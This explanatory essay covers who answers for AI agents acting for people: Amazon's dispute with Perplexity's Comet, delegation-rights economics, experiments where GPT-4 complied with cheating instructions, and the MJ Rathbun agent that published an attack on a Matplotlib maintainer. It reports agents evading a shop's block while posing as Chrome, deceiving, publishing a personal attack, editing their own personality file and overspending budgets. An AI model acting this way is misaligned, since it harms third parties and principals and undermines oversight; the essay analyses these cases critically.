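Shops and search engines already sell the best positions in their lists, but they usually label them, and customers can scroll past. An AI agent that buys a desk on its own doesn't show its principal a list. Suppose three dealers offer equally good desks for $50, and one pays the agent's provider $4 per sale to have its desk preferred. The buyer loses nothing on that purchase. But if the other dealers also have to pay to get any sales, all three will try to recover the $4 by raising their prices. It is uncertain how many providers will sell preference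 this way, although a company that gives its AI agent away has to earn money somehow.

Providers also learn a great deal about their users. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the agent takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Even so, a provider whose agent visits many shops can learn what a person considered and rejected at each, which no single shop knows. The shops learn less, because they see the agent's clicks instead of the customer's own browsing.

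### Divided loyalty and the other party

A provider also decides whom its AI agent should obey. The "principals" in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, include Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. These are the conflicting principals that Shapiro wrote about. A business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. A shopper who uses a shop's own assistant built on Claude therefore has some protection, though she shouldn't expect it to recommend a rival shop.

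The constitution also tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. This is stricter than the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, which forbid false statements of material fact but ordinarily don't count a client's lowest acceptable price as one. The desk seller's lawyer could probably say that the seller won't go below $50 when her limit is $40. Anthropic wants Claude almost never to lie, so Claude could keep her limit secret but not misstate it. If the buyer's AI agent comes from a laxer provider, Anthropic's standards may get the seller a worse price. But buyers may be more willing to close deals with an AI agent they can believe.

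Anthropic seems to regard Claude's duties in negotiation as unsettled. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that the company was consulting law firms. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without overriding the other party's interests in negotiations over prices, customer service disputes or salaries. Lawyers are sensible people to consult, but courts and professional bodies set their duties, and clients can complain to them. Anthropic alone writes Claude's duties, which apply to every negotiation Claude conducts, often on both sides.

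### Amazon and Perplexity

A platform's main power over AI agents is the power to refuse them. The leading dispute over this power is between Amazon and Perplexity. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, the dispute began in November 2024, when Perplexity placed orders for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon objected, and Perplexity agreed to stop. The lawyer writes that in August 2025 Amazon found the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping from customers' own accounts. He adds that Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser, and that when Amazon first tried to block it, Perplexity got round the block within 24 hours.

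In the letter, Amazon argued partly for openness, because a shop can monitor an AI agent that identifies itself and stop it if it causes trouble. Amazon also argued that Comet was vulnerable to attacks that could expose customers' data, and that it might not choose the best price or delivery method. For example, it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping AI agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said respect restaurants' and airlines' decisions about whether to take part.

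Perplexity told the appeals court that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon has a commercial reason to keep AI agents out, since it sells advertising on its pages and has its own shopping assistant. Perplexity also argued that customers had chosen to use Comet on their own accounts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported the appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

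Amazon's comparison with delivery apps is only partly convincing. A delivery app deals with restaurants as a separate business, whereas Comet uses the customer's existing account. Comet is more like a friend whom the customer sends to the shop with her card. A shop can refuse to serve the friend too, but it would need a better reason than it would for refusing a delivery app.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses certain computers without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's AI agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence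 that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the shop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it considered the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order, reasoning that it was the customer who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's browser, and only the browser communicated with Amazon. The judges called the AI agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as a clear improvement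 on the first one. The decision is consistent with the conclusion above that what an AI agent does within its mandate is the principal's own act, although the court was interpreting only one statute.

The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, and Ropes & Gray point out that a provider whose own servers contact the shop might lose. The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, so Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks where the decision leaves users. If customers are the ones entering the site, they may also be the ones breaking the shop's rules. Amazon probably won't want to sue its own customers, but it could close their accounts.

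Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin writes relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so the accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns those communications.

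Amazon had also begun to block Muse the evening before. It complained, much as it had about Comet, that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, so Amazon showed Muse's users a notice that the AI agent had broken Amazon's terms, which it could do without a court order. The August ruling prevents Amazon from treating Perplexity as a hacker, at least for now, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to let anyone's AI agent in. In practice, a shop's power to exclude AI agents depends mostly on whether it can recognise them.

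Amazon and Perplexity both say they are defending customers, as Bourdieu would have expected. Amazon says it is protecting their trust and data, and Perplexity says it is protecting their freedom to choose a browser. The two companies are talking about mostly the same customers, none of whom is a party to the case.

### Delegation rights

Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a rule for such disputes in *Delegation Rights*. A delegation right is an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy, such as an AI agent, do what she may already do in her account, and nothing more. She can withdraw it at any time, and the proxy acts as her representative without becoming a new account holder. The right covers only how she uses the account, so it wouldn't allow an AI agent to collect data in bulk or get past security checks.

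Their argument is mainly about investment. A provider has to spend money to make its AI agent work well with a particular shop, and no contract can cover every later change to the software. Once the provider has invested, the shop can threaten to shut the agent out unless the shop gets a larger share of the gains, a problem economists call hold-up. A provider that expects this will invest too little.

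Suppose, using invented figures, that automated shopping is worth $90 million if the users, the provider and the platform all cooperate, and that the provider must first spend $32 million adapting its AI agent. Zhang and Xu assume Shapley bargaining, in which each party gets the average of the value it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. If the platform can veto AI agents, no two parties can create any value without the third, so each gets $30 million. The provider would lose $2 million by investing, so it doesn't.

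Now suppose users have a right to delegate, and that they and the provider could produce $60 million without the platform's help. The platform then adds only $30 million, and only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders. It gets $10 million, while the users and the provider get $40 million each, so the provider now has a reason to invest.

An AI agent using a platform may cause harm, for instance by overloading the site or exposing other people's data. Suppose the harm would come to $20 million, the provider would bear $4 million of it, and precautions costing $6 million would prevent it. The provider won't spend $6 million to save $4 million. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation, in which a platform must admit AI agents that meet set standards for security, user consent and record-keeping, and may refuse the rest.

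| Who decides whether the AI agent may enter | Provider's profit | Total gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | 0, because it doesn't invest | 0 |
| The user | $40m − $32m − $4m = $4m | $90m − $32m − $20m = $38m |
| The user, if the AI agent is certified | $40m − $32m − $6m = $2m | $90m − $32m − $6m = $52m |

Certification gives the best result here, but small changes can remove its advantage. If meeting the standards cost $9 million instead of $6 million, the provider would lose money and stay out, just as it would under a veto. A platform that helped write the standards would have a reason to make them expensive. Meta could also afford these costs far more easily than a new company could. A right to delegate also cuts the platform's share from $30 million to $10 million, which gives the platform less reason to spend on things like preventing fraud.

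Zhang and Xu think the case for user control is stronger on platforms where users' and providers' own efforts create most of the value, and the case for platform control is stronger where other people's privacy is at stake. A shop might therefore have to admit AI agents that a social network could refuse, because an agent that reads someone's messages also reads what her friends wrote.

The simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate any real dispute, so nobody yet knows how much platforms discourage investment. If Amazon's letter is right, Perplexity kept investing after Amazon blocked it, but the effort went into getting round the block. This is an argument for certification, which would reward providers for making their AI agents safer and easier to identify.

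### Open markets or closed ones

Platforms have power partly because buyers and sellers have trouble finding and dealing with each other. Amazon gives sellers a standard format and shoppers a single search page, and charges fees for this. If every shopper's AI agent could talk directly to every firm's AI agent, a person looking for a desk could get offers from a thousand furniture shops without using a platform. In that case, platforms would still vet sellers and settle disputes, but they would face more competition for that work, because AI agents could easily switch platforms.

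The opposite forecast is that large companies will give people free AI agents and let those agents deal only with approved counterparts, much as phone makers control their app stores. This would keep out some fraud, and the companies might compensate users when an agent made a mistake. They could also charge firms for access and for higher rankings. Meta took a small step in this direction in March 2025, when it offered businesses AI agents that customers could reach only on Meta's own services.

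In late 2026 the closed forecast looks somewhat more likely. A few providers already account for most AI agent traffic, and Amazon has shown that a large shop will turn away a popular AI agent. Most shopping AI agents still click through pages designed for people, so there is little direct communication between AI agents on which to build an open market. Technical standards for such communication exist, but they don't help if companies refuse to connect. An open market would become more likely if a rule like certified delegation were adopted, or if shops decided they were losing too many sales by staying closed.

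An open market would be more likely to weaken shops and booking sites than providers. Without a platform's search page, a buyer's AI agent would choose which of a thousand offers he sees, using its provider's defaults. He could change shops easily, because the AI agent would fill in the forms again. Changing providers would be harder if the old AI agent had spent three years learning his tastes and the new one had to start with a five-minute chat. A right to take the record of his tastes to a rival provider would therefore help him at least as much as a right to use his AI agent on Amazon.

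## Who is to blame when an AI agent does wrong for someone?

When an AI agent harms someone, it can be hard to decide who is to blame, because a provider trained its model, a platform gave it access and a principal authorized it to act. For example, the buyer whose "solid oak" desk turned out to be veneer could reasonably feel that someone owes him an explanation, but it isn't obvious who.

### Control and knowledge

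Since Aristotle, philosophers have mostly agreed that people are to blame for something only if they had some control over it and knew what they were doing. This excuses a passenger who falls on someone when a bus brakes, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled it. But people can lose control or stay ignorant through their own fault. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel isn't controlling the car, and one who never has his brakes checked doesn't know that they are worn, but we blame both for what they did or neglected earlier.

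The seller of the desk didn't know about the false claim and had no particular reason to expect it. The provider's position is less clear, because it may know that its AI agents sometimes invent details. If one listing in 10,000 contains an invented detail that costs the buyer money, and the provider's AI agents write a million listings a year, it can expect about 100 such listings, without knowing which ones. If a simple precaution was available, such as asking sellers to confirm what a desk is made of, that seems enough to blame the provider for carelessness, but not for lying to this buyer.

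### Matthias and the responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible by ordinary standards. We normally blame the operator if someone misuses a machine, and the manufacturer if it is defective. But a learning machine's behaviour also depends on what it encounters after it leaves the factory. If neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept such harms.

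When an AI agent does harm, the person who chose to use it may be to blame. Someone who knows that an agent is unpredictable and uses it anyway has taken a risk with other people's interests, like a driver who hasn't checked the brakes. This is a good reason to blame the user if the risk was large or the user had been warned, but a weaker one if the risk was small and ordinary. Suppose a woman lets an AI agent book her dental appointments, knowing in a general way that it might misbehave. If it somehow gets the receptionist fired, she deserves a little blame at most, though the receptionist has suffered a great deal. Blaming the user therefore often narrows the gap between the blame anyone deserves and the harm done, but doesn't close it.

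In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that a person can also make herself answerable for harm an AI system caused simply by declaring that she is, much as she can give permission by consenting. She then owes the victim an explanation and a response, though she doesn't become guilty of anything. This would help the buyer of the desk, who mainly wants someone to deal with his complaint. But it depends on someone volunteering, and the people most at fault may be the least willing to do so.

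Danaher, who defended some uses of AI assistants, has also defended some responsibility gaps. His argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns choices in which every option seriously wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for years, and the family of the patient who died may blame her for life. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to bear that guilt or blame. Danaher accepts that this has drawbacks. His argument also applies to few of the things people ask AI agents to do, since most of them, like deciding whether to call the desk oak, involve no tragic choice.

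### Blaming whoever is nearest

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how blame for an accident involving an automated system can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. She compared that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions for which automation had left them little practice. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors.

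Elish's worry applies most directly to people whose job is to supervise AI agents. Engineers at Anthropic, for instance, can read only a fraction of what their AI agents write. If a company required its engineers to approve all that output, they would have little real control over work that was formally under their control. When something went wrong, the company could blame the engineer who had approved it.

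The same facts can produce a responsibility gap or a moral crumple zone. Because the person nearest the harm lacked control, people either blame nobody or blame her unfairly. Always finding somebody to blame would therefore be a poor solution to Matthias's problem.

### Reporting dice through a machine

So far the principals have been innocent or careless. But if an AI agent makes it unclear who is to blame, some people may use one for that reason. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, for which an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves,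 and others had to instruct a simple program to do it.

| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each roll | 95% |
| Through rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through training examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to all sixes | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

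In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as when delegation was required, so the pattern doesn't depend on forcing people to use a machine.

The 15% figure is slightly less dramatic than it looks. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. But they would have chosen maximum profit only 14% of the time too. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, more than 84% cheated, and between a third and a half of them cheated as much as they could. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what chance would produce. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the sums people reported and when they changed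 the dial's labels.

In later experiments with language models, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words, for a machine and for another person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from machines than from other people. When the instructions asked for full cheating, 42% of the people who received them complied, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports. In a second task, people could understate their earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When the instructions were fully dishonest, 26% of people followed them, and GPT-4 did so in 61% of its responses.

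Machines can therefore increase cheating even if people don't ask for more of it. By their own account, 55 of the 390 people (14%) asked the machine to cheat fully. At that rate, about 140 out of 1,000 such people would ask. Human helpers would carry out 59 of those requests, and GPT-4 130.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that someone carries out without moral scrutiny. GPT-4's zone was clearly much wider than most people's. Köbis and colleagues narrowed it by ending the instructions with a sentence that explicitly forbade misreporting the die. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect on the newer models they tested. All these models are now old, and the sums were tiny, so the exact rates are weak evidence about AI agents in late 2026. The effect of the dial will probably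 last longer, because it is an effect on people's behaviour.

### Why vague goals invite cheating

Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating feel less like cheating. Most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules has to tell the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 1, while turning a dial to "maximize profit" only asks for more money and leaves the program to work out how to get it.

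When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what the program would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. So participants could know enough to be blamed while avoiding the discomfort that usually comes with knowing. A vague goal seems to reduce people's feelings of guilt much more than it reduces their blame.

The seller of the desk probably never imagined that her AI agent would lie, even though telling it to get as much as it could sounds a lot like setting the dial to maximum profit. A furniture dealer who notices that his AI agent keeps describing veneer as oak, and doesn't change its instructions, is much closer to the people who chose that setting.

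People usually brief AI agents in their own words, so it is mildly reassuring that those who wrote instructions this way were about as honest as those who wrote rules. But typing "maximise profit" is as easy as turning a dial to it. People can also delegate dishonesty by choosing a dishonest machine. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose among humans and machines with different records of reporting dice rolls, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Someone could similarly choose a provider because its AI agents are ruthless, without ever giving a dishonest instruction.

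### Fairer bargaining through a program

Other experiments suggest that delegation can improve people's behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch studied this effect in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018). In another game, each member of a group loses money unless the group reaches a common target. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that groups succeeded more often when members delegated to programs.

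Han and colleagues explain this as a kind of commitment. A person who sees others contribute nothing in the first round may stop contributing out of anger, but she can't do so if she has already programmed her contributions. Even when people could revise their programs between games, a bad first round seemed to affect them less.

Commitment alone doesn't explain why people cheated with dice, since those who wrote rules also committed themselves in advance and were still less honest than people who reported their own rolls. Perhaps delegation weakens the feelings people would have had if they had acted themselves. In bargaining, these include anger and greed, which make people unfair. When people report a die roll, they include the unease of entering a 6 while looking at a 1, which keeps people honest. The games also differ because the other side can refuse a greedy offer, but nobody could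 refuse a false report of a die roll.

The way people give instructions may matter too. Programming a fair bargainer usually means stating what to offer, which is more like writing rules than turning a dial. Researchers could test this by having people in both games use either rules or a dial. If vagueness is the main problem, a dial marked "maximize profit" should make people bargain less fairly as well.

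Delegation in general may not produce much fairness. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose human representatives to share money for them and tended to pick those who gave least. People's standards for a representative are also unstable. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that dealing with an artificial agent could change which negotiating tactics people endorsed, often dramatically.

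### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the program run faster. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, the same software that made Jack Luo's dating profile. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The maintainers had also set the task aside for beginners to learn on, as he explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. They later decided that the speed gain was too unreliable to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

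The AI agent Rathbun searched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It then linked to the post from the project's page, telling him to "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). According to the agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the whole episode took place within two hours. In the log, the agent called the post a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned.

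The AI agent soon published an apology, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the internet comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its account first.

The operator, Rathbun's principal, later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. By this account, which Shambaugh published, the operator told Rathbun to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, then gave it little guidance. When Rathbun reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. (One sentence of the account reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing.) After the complaints began, the operator told Rathbun to act more professionally and left it running for six days.

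The operator also released the file that set Rathbun's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The file also had a rule against being "an asshole", so the attack was arguably outside Rathbun's mandate, although other lines encouraged it. The operator didn't know when some of those lines had appeared, because Rathbun could edit the file.

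Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that Rathbun acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI agent. His best evidence for autonomy is that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That shows that software was running, but a person could still have sent it a message in the eight hours before the attack.

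### What each party did and knew

The table assumes that the operator's account is true.

| Party | What it did | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Let the AI agent publish and reply without asking | That nobody was checking its posts, and, soon afterwards, that people were complaining | Read posts first, or remove the attack and stop the AI agent |
| OpenClaw's makers | Built software that lets an AI agent rewrite its own personality file | Presumably that some AI agents would misbehave, but nothing about Shambaugh | Require approval before an AI agent publishes anything |
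| Model providers | Supplied the models that wrote the text | At most part of what the AI agent was doing | Train models to refuse to write personal attacks |
| AI agent | Researched Shambaugh, then wrote and published the attack | Why he had rejected the change, and that the post would be public and permanent | Accept the decision, or delete the post |

Rathbun is close to the machine Matthias had in mind, since even its personality could change after the operator switched it on. The operator could still have foreseen that an AI agent told to hold strong opinions, publish often and not ask first would sooner or later abuse someone in public. They could hardly have predicted an attack on this maintainer on this day, but people rarely foresee harm in such detail. The reply that someone chose to deploy the machine therefore works well here, and it justifies giving the operator more than a trace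 of blame.

After the complaints, there is no gap in responsibility, because the operator knew that something had gone wrong and could have removed the post in a minute, but left it up. This was an ordinary failure to act, and the operator is to blame for it whether or not Rathbun wrote the post by itself.

The operator was slow to take responsibility in Kiener's sense. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh had already described the harm at length, so the "if" is hard to excuse. The operator deserves some credit for answering some questions, but an anonymous person can stop answering at any time. Danaher's argument doesn't help the operator either, because rejecting a small piece of code wasn't tragic.

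The makers of OpenClaw deserve some blame if they could have foreseen such attacks and prevented them with little effort. Shambaugh quotes lines from the software's default personality file that tell an AI agent to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking. These instructions are harmless in a private assistant but riskier in one that can publish. But the makers didn't give Rathbun a blog, and the operator's version of the file was more combative than theirs.

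The providers are harder to judge because outsiders don't know who they were. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the model as unidentified. The operator switched between several companies' models so that none of them could see everything Rathbun did, which weakens any claim that a provider should have noticed. A provider could still be at fault for a model that would write such a post after so little encouragement. Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT and Claude would refuse if someone asked for one on their websites, but an AI agent that has spent hours defending its work may present the request differently.

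The operator had plenty of control and chose not to use it, so blaming the operator doesn't create a moral crumple zone. Shambaugh may be the closest match to Elish's pilots. For the first few days he was the only person in the dispute whose name anyone knew, and many strangers blamed him. As with the pilots, people blamed the most visible person, though the comparison is loose because Shambaugh wasn't operating anything.

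Whether the operator ordered the attack matters a good deal for blame, because ordering an attack is much worse than failing to prevent one. Shambaugh argues that the question matters less than people think, since both possibilities are alarming, and that is right about the danger to other people. An order is very hard to prove, because an operator who gave one would have every reason to tell the same story as one who didn't. Part of what looks like a responsibility gap may therefore just be missing evidence.

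### Can an AI agent take the blame?

Rathbun chose its target and wrote down its reasons, and in a person we would call that malice. In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (Undark, March 2026), Adam Schiavi, a bioethicist and intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins, argues that holding AI agents responsible would still be a mistake. He writes that an agent can simulate regret but cannot truly apologise, repair the damage or bear a sanction. He fears that treating it as a person would allow "responsibility laundering", in which people say the bot did it.

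He is probably right about apologies, for the reasons given above about regret. For example, after attacking someone's character, Rathbun promised in its apology to "do better about reading project policies", as quoted by the blogger DeepakNess. It is odd that Rathbun seemed to regret breaking the policies more than the attack.

The claim about repair is too strong, because an AI agent with access to an account can delete a post, publish a correction or refund money. Rathbun had already deleted and reposted a comment to fix a wrong link, so it had at least some of the skills it needed to undo the harm, but it showed no sign of caring whether the harm was undone.

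An operator can sanction an AI agent by switching it off or rewriting its instructions, and either may protect other people. But punishment is also supposed to matter to the one who receives it. Shambaugh points out that an AI agent is easy to edit and can be copied endlessly, so it isn't clear what there would be to punish. Schiavi notes that AI agents with a goal may have an incentive to resist being shut down. That incentive doesn't show that a shutdown would matter to them, since a chess program also avoids losing its queen and nobody thinks taking the queen punishes it.

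Even if all three claims were true, they wouldn't show that an AI agent can't be at fault. A murderer who dies before the police find him can't apologise, make amends or go to prison, but he is still to blame. Schiavi's argument is about what blame is for. If people blame one another partly to get explanations, amends and better behaviour, they have little reason to blame something that offers these only by accident, and good reason to blame someone who can offer them deliberately.

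Rathbun argued the opposite in a comment that Shambaugh quotes. It said that "the operator is responsible" is too simple, because an operator has few ways to discipline an AI agent and its own operator had asked it to behave better only after the attack. But the late request counts against the operator, who could have asked earlier, and an operator who can't correct an AI agent has a reason to stop running it.

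### Authorized agency

Schiavi proposes a set of rules that he calls authorized agency:

- An *authority envelope* states what the AI agent may do, to whom, with what data and for what purpose, and when it must stop or ask.
- A *human-of-record* is a publicly named person who approved the envelope and answers for what the AI agent does, even outside it.
- *Interrupt authority* is that person's right to pause or disable the AI agent without being penalised for it.
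- An *answerability chain* is a record that leads from each action back to the person who authorised it.

The human-of-record turns Kiener's idea into a requirement. Someone must take responsibility before the AI agent starts, instead of deciding afterwards whether to come forward. Ars Technica's coverage of the attack shows how much it can help to know who is responsible. Its article included quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The AI's mistake was much like calling the desk oak, but there was a reporter and a publication to complain to. The reporter apologised and the magazine retracted the article. Shambaugh treats this as an example of accountability working.

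In Rathbun's case the envelope would probably have helped most. It might have allowed the AI agent to submit code and answer technical questions, but required it to ask before writing about a named person. Interrupt authority would have helped less, because the operator already had it. The AI agent went from submitting its code to attacking Shambaugh within two hours, so only someone watching could have stopped it in time. A narrow envelope might also reduce the temptation that Köbis and colleagues found, because it makes people spell out what they want.

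The proposal has a weakness that Elish would recognise, because a company could name a junior employee as the human-of-record for 500 AI agents and let her take the blame for all of them. Schiavi anticipates part of this by insisting that the person have real authority and that nobody penalise her for stopping an agent. But the employee also needs enough time to know what she is answering for. It would be fairer to name someone who gains from the agents' work and can change the envelope and decide how many agents run.

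The person who answers for an AI agent isn't always to blame for what it does. If the agent goes beyond carefully set limits in a way that nobody could have expected, that person can owe the victim an explanation and a remedy without having done anything wrong. People already accept this in other settings. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window usually apologises and pays, and the neighbour doesn't have to think she is a bad parent.

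Rathbun's operator would have had no reason to sign up. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators traceable and oblige platforms to enforce them, because people can run openly available models on their own computers, where no provider can step in. GitHub, where the dispute took place, could require a named person behind each account that an AI agent uses. It would then have to detect agents whose owners don't disclose them. It would also have to protect the names, since some people angry about Rathbun might have gone looking for its operator. Shambaugh found clues to where the operator lived but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

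## Who is liable in law for what an AI agent does?

If a firm's delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the firm usually has to pay, even if it trained him well and nobody blames the firm. Courts have long used the law of agency when people act through others. Its rules assume that the go-between is a person, so lawyers disagree about how to apply them to AI agents.

### What makes someone an agent in law

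American courts often follow the Restatement, a summary of case law by judges, professors and practising lawyers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees.

An AI agent can do work on someone's behalf, but it doesn't meet the rest of this definition. Only a person can be an agent in law, though companies count as persons. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on the subject that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Software also can't agree to anything in the legal sense. Whether the user controls an AI agent is less clear, because the user can set stricter limits than any employee would accept, but the provider can change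 the underlying model overnight.

The fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal first, causes the most trouble in practice. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and the principal could sue. An AI agent has no money to compensate the user, who may never learn about the cheaper offer.

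### Tool or something like an agent

Many lawyers treat the AI agent as a tool of the person who uses it. American legislation already takes this approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the main provision, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The two AI agents in the desk sale could therefore make a binding contract.

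The Act's drafters wrote in their official comments that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They were thinking of programs that reorder stock when it runs low. But they foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to take those abilities into account.

Other lawyers borrow rules from the law of agency without treating the AI agent as a person. They ask what the user authorised and what the other party could reasonably believe the user had authorised, as they would with a human go-between. This could matter when an AI agent exceeds its authority. If the agent is only a tool, its user seems to be bound by whatever it does, but if the rules about authority apply, the user may not be bound.

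### The $900 phone

Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000. His AI agent agreed to pay $900. The example comes from simulations that Zhu, Sun and colleagues ran for *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). They told the buyers' AI agents to accept a deal only if it was within budget. The agents broke this rule in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. The models are now old, but a dispute over such a purchase could easily arise with newer ones. Suppose the buyer is a real person who gave his AI agent his login and card, and the seller is a shop.

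An agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants it done. "Don't spend more than $500" rules out spending $900. "I'm hoping to spend about $500" might allow $520, but surely not $900. So the AI agent had no actual authority to spend that much, and if this were the only rule, the buyer would owe nothing and the shop would lose a sale.

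A human agent who overspent would have to repay the excess. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent authorized to spend $100 on a courier spends $150 and owes the principal $50. By the same rule, a human shopper would owe the buyer of the phone $400. An AI agent can't pay, so someone else has to bear the loss.

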